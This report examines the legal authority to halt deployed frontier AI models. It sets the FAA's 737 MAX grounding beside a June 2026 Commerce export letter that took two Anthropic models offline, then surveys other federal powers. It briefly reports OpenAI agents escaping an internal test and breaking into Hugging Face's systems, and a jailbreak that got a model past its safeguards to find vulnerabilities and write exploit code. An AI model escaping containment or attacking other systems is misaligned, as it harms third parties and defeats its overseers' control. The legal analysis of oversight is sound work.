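# Legal authority to halt a deployed frontier AI model in the United States and other countries

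## What would count as legal authority to halt a deployed AI model?

Legal authority to halt a deployed AI model is the power of a government or court to make a company restrict, suspend or shut down a model that people are already using. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop. Rules on testing and disclosure mostly apply before or at a model's release. A halt comes later, when customers depend on the model and copies may exist in several places, so it needs its own legal basis. The subject drew attention in June 2026, after a US export-control order led Anthropic to take two models offline. *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), published by Digital Watch, asked who has the authority to switch off such a model.

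### How a model reaches its users

A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). So a regulator who wants to stop a model has to know where the copies are.

Most frontier models run as hosted services. The developer keeps the weights on servers that it or a partner controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Because the weights never leave those servers, the developer can cut off one account or every account. A cutoff can also affect more people than intended. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic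 could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

A cloud company often owns the data centre that runs a developer's model, and it may also sell access to the model under its own contracts. Rozenshtein notes that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. A halt order could therefore go to either the developer or the cloud company, and an order to one may leave the other's customers connected.

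Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A government can order the developer to take the weights down and websites to stop distributing them, but copies already on private machines keep working, and no single party can withdraw them all.

Companies also use and test models internally, sometimes before any customer has seen them, and this can cause harm outside the company. The legal scholar Oren Perez describes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) how OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) escaped an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to that test.

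### What halting can mean

A developer can close a model to new customers while leaving existing ones connected. It can disable a single capability. For example, Anthropic's public Claude Fable 5 was the same model as its restricted Claude Mythos 5, but it ran behind classifiers, programs that screened requests and diverted those about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A developer can also suspend the service for everyone until some condition is met, while keeping the weights. Or it can recall the model by getting customers who hold copies to delete or disable them.

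Power to order one of these acts does not include power to order the others. A regulator who can only demand better filters has nothing left to order if the filters fail, while one who can only suspend a model entirely may hesitate to do so, particularly with a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. An order can also affect more users than it covers, as in the June 2026 case, when an order about some users led to a suspension for all of them.

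### Three meanings of "kill switch"

In much of the public argument, "kill switch" refers to three different things: a developer's technical ability to stop its model, a developer's legal duty to keep or use that ability, and a government's power to order a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would place a requirement on the companies, according to Yona's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (2026). DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes calls for a government kill switch. Rozenshtein used the phrase for the practical effect of an export-control order.

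Perez objects to the vocabulary because it makes a question of institutional design sound like a problem for engineers. People who are able and permitted to stop something may still not do it, and his simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a transit station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The button worked, was in plain view, and could be pressed by anyone, but nobody pressed it before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

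With AI models, too, the capability to shut down a system, the legal power to order a shutdown and the duty to carry one out can exist separately. Anthropic could cut off its users long before any official told it to, so it had the capability while the government's power remained uncertain. Once a model's weights are published, a court could lawfully order a shutdown that no company is able to carry out. A duty can also exist where there is little or no public power. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to suspend them when they have reason to consider that the system presents a risk. Under such a duty, the company makes the first judgment, which Perez counts among the weaknesses of the present law because the company is judging its own case.

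Aviation has the same distinction. After its crash in March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its own Boeing 737 MAX 8 jets, and several airlines followed. *Grounding*, a legal commentary on aircraft suspensions from Loyola University Chicago, describes this kind of decision as the airline policing itself. A ban by a national regulator has a different source of authority, even though the aircraft are parked in both cases.

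### Six questions to ask of any law

Perez analyzes a stop along four dimensions: what interruption is technically possible, who may order it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. His scheme covers escalators and railways as well as AI. Its legal side is more useful for comparing statutes when divided into six narrower questions.

1. Who may order the halt? It may be an agency head acting alone, a minister, or a judge whom an agency has first to persuade.
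2. On what trigger? This covers both the finding that the official must make and the amount of evidence it takes.
3. What measure can the order impose, and on whom?
4. Does the order bind at once, or only after a court has ruled?
5. What penalty backs it?
6. How do courts review the order, and what has to happen before it lifts?

The fourth question tends to get the most attention, because software can do damage before a court can hold a hearing. The second and sixth deserve as much. Without a stated trigger, an official who can order an immediate halt can use that power against a company he dislikes, and a halt with no condition for ending it is effectively a ban.

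### A complete answer: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737-8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737-8 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. Three days after the second, Daniel Elwell, acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), grounded every 737 MAX under American jurisdiction. His order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), is barely two pages long and answers each of the six questions.

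Section 46105(c) of title 49, in the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, gives this power to one official, the FAA Administrator, who can act on his own initiative or on a complaint. He must be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" that relates to safety in air commerce and requires immediate action, so Elwell did not have to prove what had caused the crashes, and he did not claim to know. He relied on new information from the Ethiopian wreckage and refined satellite data about the flight path, which together indicated some similarities between the accidents and therefore a possible shared cause.

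The order was broad, with exceptions where a complete stop would have been dangerous or self-defeating. US airlines could not fly the aircraft anywhere, and nobody could fly it in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. Operators could get permits to fly without passengers to a storage base or repair shop, and Boeing could keep test-flying design changes that might allow the FAA to lift the order. The FAA had already tried a milder measure. After the Lion Air crash, it required changes to the flight manual that told crews how to respond if the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down, began to move by itself.

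The order took effect immediately. FAA orders normally take effect after a reasonable time, but in an emergency the Administrator may issue them "with or without notice" and without following the usual administrative procedure. A pilot who disobeyed faced a penalty of up to $1,466 a flight, and other individuals and small businesses up to $13,333. These sums are small for an industry of this size. Losing its operating certificate was a greater threat to an airline, because it would have put the airline out of business. The FAA could also ask a federal court to enforce the ban.

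Court review came after the order, and anyone with a substantial interest in it had sixty days to petition a federal appeals court. Under *49 USC 46110*, the court can suspend an FAA order for good cause while the case runs, after reasonable notice to the agency. The court must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

### How the aircraft returned to service

Elwell's order had no expiry date and was to remain in effect until the Administrator found the ban no longer necessary. As a check, the statute requires the Administrator to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately and to give it preference when practicable. That duty guarantees little about when the proceeding will finish. The FAA published its proposed repair rule on 6 August 2020, nearly seventeen months after the grounding.

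The fault lay largely in software. A flight-control function called MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down if a single sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA's final repair rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), required new software that compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It also limits MCAS to acting once per high reading, and weakly enough that the pilot can control the aircraft with the control column alone. Each aircraft also needed rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a trial flight.

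The FAA received about 230 submissions on the draft. Relatives of the Ethiopian Airlines victims and a British pilots' association wanted at least three sensor readings, so that the system could identify a faulty one and keep working. The FAA kept two, reasoning that the aircraft can still fly and land safely with MCAS off. A panel of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the redesign, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in evaluating the training pilots would need.

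On 18 November 2020 a new Administrator, Steve Dickson, lifted the ban in stages, which he set out in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). The ban ended immediately for newly certified aircraft and for foreign-registered aircraft in US airspace. For the existing US fleet, it ended two days later, when the repair rule was published. That rule prohibited flight until the owner had made the repairs, so an ordinary regulation replaced the emergency order without a gap. In its running updates on the case, the FAA (2021) listed what else had to happen before the aircraft could fly: FAA approval of each airline's revised pilot training, maintenance on parked aircraft, and an in-person inspection of every 737 MAX built since the grounding.

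Two cautions apply to using this as a template. First, a regulator with a clear power may not use it promptly. *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (Axios, 2019) reports that regulators from dozens of countries, including Canada and the EU, had grounded the aircraft while the FAA was still vouching for its safety. Second, the FAA had already certified the design and licensed the airlines, so it had certificates to revoke, and it had written standards for judging the repair. It said repeatedly that it would lift the order only once its experts were satisfied that the aircraft met those standards. Whoever halts an AI model will need something equivalent, or nobody will be able to tell when the halt should end. Rozenshtein made a similar complaint about the June 2026 order, calling it a "standardless export letter" that rested on contested technical facts.

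### Two weaker powers

Some American laws instead require a court to order the halt. Under federal workplace-safety law (*Injunction proceedings* in the U.S. Code), an inspector who finds an imminent danger of death or serious physical harm cannot close the site. The inspector tells the workers and the employer about the danger and recommends that the Secretary of Labor seek a court order. The Secretary must then petition a federal district court, and only the judge can order the site to stop work.

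This process can be quick, because a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer, though the order then lasts five days at most. Unlike the FAA, however, the Secretary has to convince a judge. The court's order must also allow the people needed for a safe shutdown to stay, for much the same reason that the FAA let airborne planes land. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to act, an employee at risk can sue to compel action, a remedy that the FAA's emergency clause lacks.

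Section 303 of the Clean Air Act falls between the two. When the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency has evidence that a pollution source presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health or welfare or to the environment, the first recourse is a lawsuit. If a lawsuit cannot assure prompt protection, the administrator may issue an order that is binding as soon as it is issued. Before either step, the administrator must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm that the information is accurate. The order lapses after sixty days unless the administrator files suit within that time, in which case it runs another fourteen days or for as long as the court allows. Congress raised the initial limit from twenty-four hours to sixty days in 1990, but the agency must still sue to keep an order in force beyond it.

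Any of the three approaches could work for AI. The aviation approach suits a danger that spreads quickly and a regulator with technical knowledge. The Clean Air Act approach seems better when the regulator is new and untested, because it lets the government act just as quickly at first but then requires it to defend itself in court.

### The claim under test

People debating frontier AI often claim that no jurisdiction has clear authority to shut down a model once it is in use. The best-documented related claim comes from Perez, who argues that no American legal instrument written specifically for AI confers the power to halt a system in operation. He also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to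 preserve and when operation may resume.

That finding is narrower than the common claim because a law can apply to AI without mentioning it. Congress wrote the FAA's emergency clause in 1958, long before anyone had designed MCAS, yet the clause clearly gave the agency authority over the 737 MAX. The finding is also more demanding, because a power can be usable without being complete. The FAA's clause contains no instructions on preserving evidence, but the agency still used it to ground the fleet.

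"Clear" therefore needs a definition under which the claim could be false. On a fair definition, authority is clear if a lawyer could read the law in force, before any emergency, and answer the six questions for a frontier model that people are already using. Authority that officials assemble afterwards from general statutes may turn out to be lawful without being clear in this sense. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis for the June 2026 order at least plausible, but it was not clear, since the government had not made it public. One jurisdiction that meets the definition is enough to refute the claim. A law that answers only four or five of the questions would refute it in part, and how far would depend largely on which answers were missing.

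## How did the US government take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026?

On 16 June 2026, the day after Rozenshtein published his analysis, Bloomberg published the letter behind the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce, had written to tell Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export either model or release it to a foreign national. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, which Lutnick had not told it to do, because it could not separate its foreign users from the rest in the time it had. Lutnick had a fairly strong legal basis for restricting access by the foreign employees who handle the models' weights, but a weak one for restricting access by ordinary users, who were nearly everyone affected.

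### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). No law required that approval, as an executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between developers and the government.

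Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

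Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to apply for an individual licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes this wording from a copy of the letter. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any entity incorporated outside the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Anthropic had roughly ninety minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

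The order was in writing, although early accounts left some doubt about that. Anthropic says it received the evidence for the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as an order to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, but Lutnick's operative sentence covers exports, re-exports and transfers and does not mention access. That difference later became central to the legal argument, but with ninety minutes and a threat of prosecution, the company had little reason to rely on the narrower reading.

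Anthropic suspended both models for all users that evening and left its other models running. Although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic, the suspension also cut off customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's case. Rozenshtein reports Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials had pleaded with the company for hours before turning to export controls, according to the Atlantic Council.

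Lutnick mentioned none of this in his letter, citing instead a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026).

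Anthropic described the jailbreak as a narrow one, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Its engineers later gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had got past the filters only for requests within that margin. It added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which, unlike this one, would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

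*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a third explanation, a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That would fit the military-intelligence ground better than the jailbreak does, but the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with it.

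The replication tests are the most specific evidence on either side, but Anthropic ran them on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a sensitive capability. Anthropic's results, even if accurate, are evidence against only the first reason. Officials who held the second view could disregard them and argue that waiting for proof of a new danger means acting too late. But that view would also require them to restrict GPT-5.5 and other models with similar abilities, which the government reportedly had no plans to do. Some observers suspected retaliation because of this selective treatment and because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

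### How access returned

Talks began immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Allies also wanted the models back. President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The less protected model therefore came back first, which is odd if the main worry was the failure of Fable's safeguards. The decision makes more sense as export control,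 because Commerce could name every organisation that would receive Mythos but not every member of the public who would use Fable.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic says the classifier does so in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that the government's own evaluators at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent his first letter, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

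Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and confirmed it on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access. Since the licence requirement was gone, that limit appears to have rested on Anthropic's agreement with the government.

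After the settlement, Commerce could still reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", Lutnick wrote. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The FAA had published the repairs required before the 737 MAX could fly again and taken comments on them. Anthropic and Commerce instead settled the terms for Fable 5 in private, so another developer cannot tell from them what it would have to do to get its own model released.

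### The legal basis in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly set out in advance what needs a licence. BIS can act faster by sending an is-informed letter, in which it privately tells one company that a particular kind of transaction now requires a licence. The requirement binds immediately, without public notice or comment.

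Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They usually concern dealings with specific buyers and often come before a public rule. Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover every foreign person in the world. He also bypassed the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not require their sign-off.

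One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires before officials identify a technology as subject to control. Kessler's later answer about is-informed letters in general does not resolve that question, because a regulation that allows a quick letter cannot override a step required by statute.

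The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for finding such a risk. But it says that using this ground to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented. Commerce could reply that a Chinese agency can easily open an account through a third country, and that the rule covers diversion as well as direct supply. That argument supports checking foreign customers, but it only weakly supports requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer at an American firm or a British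 government tester.

### Does using a model remotely export it?

A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, the law also treats this as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). For example, an engineer who hands restricted chip designs to a foreign colleague in California may need a licence.

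Model weights fit these rules well, since whoever receives a copy has the technology. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both say that giving a foreign employee access to the weights probably counts as a release. But even for weights, the government had weakened its own position in May 2025, when the Trump administration abandoned a rule from that January that would have put certain model weights on the control list.

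Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive the weights, and Commerce had long treated this kind of service as outside export control. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export when no software code or technology is transferred, and companies across the industry rely on these opinions. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. The House seems to have shared this understanding, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already applied.

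Commerce has two ways around the problem. One is to argue that access to a chatbot counts as a release because of distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that programmers wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a chatbot one. An order aimed at distillation would also naturally target mass querying, which few of Fable's users were doing.

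The other legal argument is based on what the model writes. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein suggested that a sufficiently dangerous answer from Fable could itself be controlled technology, and the answer is plainly released to any foreign user who receives it. This argument is better, but Lutnick did not make it. He required a licence for the two models as such, and did not identify the outputs that concerned him or the controlled items they would help someone build. The argument also would not cover a foreign user who asks Fable for something harmless, such as a cooking recipe.

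The two analyses are closer than their conclusions suggest. Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein found the framework plausible on its face but thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay, written after the letter was published, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Publication hurt the government's case because it showed that Lutnick had not used the outputs theory. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, went further and argued that the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

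### What a court could do

The weakness of the theory matters less because courts cannot review it in the ordinary way. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down most federal agencies' decisions if they are arbitrary or badly explained. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts Commerce's export-control decisions from that review. A challenger can still argue that the order violates the Constitution or that the official exceeded the powers Congress granted.

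The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington considered whether the department had exceeded its powers, but it required the company to show a breach of a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and the company failed to get an injunction. Under that test, someone challenging the June order would have to show that "export" and "release" clearly exclude remote use, not just that this is the better reading of ambiguous words. BIS's old advisory opinions help, but they are the agency's own interpretations and not part of the Act. The skipped public-notice process may be the more promising complaint, because the statute itself includes that step.

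Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, was the first to challenge the order in court. It had built Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order and indicating that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), and argued that no existing control classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

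A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which gave the government grounds to argue that there was no order left for the judge to overturn. An official who can impose a halt in ninety minutes and withdraw it in under three weeks may never have to defend it in court. The FAA issued its grounding order just as quickly, but the statute behind that order guaranteed a right to challenge it in an appeals court.

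### Models that the power would miss

If a developer offered a model only on American servers and only to people it had confirmed to be US citizens or permanent residents, and let only such people handle the weights, there would be no export or deemed export for Commerce to license. Lutnick's reference to in-country transfers does not change this, because in the regulations that phrase means a change of user or purpose within a foreign country. The June letter stopped domestic use as well because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality. A developer with a dependable identity check could lose its foreign business but keep serving Americans, however dangerous the model.

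Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and this part has the best legal support, at least for those who work with the weights. Such a restriction could badly disrupt a laboratory, because many leading AI researchers are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. It would not require the company to stop using the model internally, though, because managers could move foreign staff to other work and let American colleagues continue.

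This makes the power less useful against loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, whatever the nationality of its users. When OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a licence requirement for foreign nationals would not have let Commerce directly end the test. Export law would become relevant if an agent tried to copy its weights to a server abroad, but by then officials would need to stop the model, and a licence requirement would do little to help.

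Open-weight models are also largely outside the regulations, which exempt software that its maker has already made widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5. The exemption fits a model that anyone can download much better than one whose users never receive a copy.

The power is therefore strongest against a developer like Anthropic, with a hosted model, customers around the world, foreign staff and no quick way to tell its users apart. Most leading American developers share at least the first three features, so the legal gaps may matter less in practice than in theory, but they would matter most in a domestic emergency.

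### GPT-5.6 and the prospect of another letter

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, the government held back a competing model without issuing an order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI said it had previewed the model's abilities to officials and was limiting the first release at their request. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and the strongest path to wider availability in the coming weeks. Axios reports that OpenAI had also told the government such reviews were not sustainable.

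This was a delay, and no existing customer lost a service, because GPT-5.6 had not yet reached the general public. For people waiting to use the model, it worked much like a temporary ban. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and the executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. But the company had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening, so a request made then put pressure on OpenAI even without an explicit threat. Because it was only a request, there is no order for a court to review.

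In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer ignores the executive order's voluntary process. His reply and the right that Lutnick reserved on 30 June together amount to an official statement that Commerce may use export controls against a model again.

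Commerce could rely on a published rule next time. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control in category 0Y521, a holding class that BIS could use for models above a stated technical threshold. Developers would then know in advance which models the government considered dangerous enough to restrict. Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". A published threshold would avoid the secrecy of the June order and establish which models need an export licence. It would not fix the order's main legal defect, because it would still be unclear whether a person who types a question into one of those models has received an export.

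## Which other federal powers could stop a model today?

Apart from export controls, no federal official has clear power to order an American developer to switch off a model because it endangers people in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, comes closest, because it could sue and ask a judge for an urgent order. The other powers depend on a foreign connection, cover only what the government buys, or would require a president to apply a wartime law more broadly than any previous president has.

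The best starting list is *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. It ranks existing powers by how useful they might be for tracking and licensing frontier models, and concludes that they could not support a complete licensing system. Halting one model already in use is a smaller task, so a power of little use for tracking or licensing might still be enough.

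The memorandum is also out of date. It takes several examples from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and it predates the June 2026 export letter and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Its prediction of new uses of export controls on AI "in the near future" was correct, as was its description of the is-informed letter as the fast way to impose them.

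### Emergency powers over foreign dealings

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. Once the President declares a national emergency, he may "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat, wholly or substantially from outside the United States, to national security, foreign policy or the economy. An order can take effect as soon as the President signs it, and wilful violation is a crime.

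Under IEEPA, the government would not have to treat a chatbot session as an "export", as Commerce had to in June. IEEPA covers transactions, and a subscription sold to a customer in Toronto is plainly a transaction with a foreign national. LawAI suggests that a president could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

However, Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from IEEPA. Those exemptions helped defeat the first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020, when federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's orders against the app. A chatbot's answers seem to resemble informational materials at least as much as short videos do. LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exemptions cover even a transfer of model weights.

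The foreign-threat requirement is the bigger obstacle. President Obama declared an emergency in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad, and a president could similarly argue that foreign hackers would use a dangerous model. That reasoning supports cutting off foreign customers but not customers in the United States, and it fails altogether if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

Since 2019 Commerce has also used IEEPA to regulate foreign technology supply chains. Its rules let the Secretary prohibit dealings in information technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, if the dealings pose an undue or unacceptable risk. In June 2024 Commerce applied the rules to Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, banning new sales in the United States and, from that September, software updates. Existing customers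 could keep running the copies they had.

The federal government has a tested way to withdraw software that Americans already use, provided the supplier is Russian or Chinese. The Commerce Department could plausibly use this power against a chatbot that a Chinese company hosts, but not against OpenAI or Anthropic. The power would also achieve little against a Chinese open-weight model running on an American firm's own servers.

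### The Defense Production Act

LawAI put the Defense Production Act first on its list. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. Title I lets the President require companies to perform some contracts before others, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary to promote the national defence. Congress has widened the definition of national defence so often that this condition is easy to meet. Official guidance already says the Title I powers can be used to prevent or respond to cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism.

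A power to decide what a factory makes first is poorly suited to making it stop. LawAI describes an indirect method in which the government orders a company to prioritise work other than dangerous frontier models. For a hosted model, officials might place priority orders for so much of the data centre's computing capacity that none was left to serve customers. The allocation power would be more direct, but no president has used it since the end of the Cold War.

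Critics of Biden's order argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to promote production, not restrict it. LawAI called that argument legally dubious, but it was defending section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies. The objection is stronger against using the Act to halt a model. Title I also bars the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to national defence and that the military's needs can't be met any other way. It would be strange to make that finding about a model in order to halt it.

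In June 2026 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to raise munitions output through voluntary agreements with manufacturers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. In November, Pentagon leaders reportedly discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia, the chipmaker, to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One official said they could have forced the company to shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations took place. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays both accounts from The Washington Post. If the report is accurate, the Act would have been useful as a threat, since nothing in it lets a president choose a company's chief executive.

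A government lawyer would also have to check that Title I is still in force. Congress has to keep renewing it, and the term that LawAI gives ended in September 2025. The munitions order doesn't show that Title I was renewed, because the order relies on the section on voluntary agreements, one of the few that never expire. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the law as a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy, and the Nvidia discussions, if they happened, suggest that officials assumed they could use it.

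### Closing a data centre under the Communications Act

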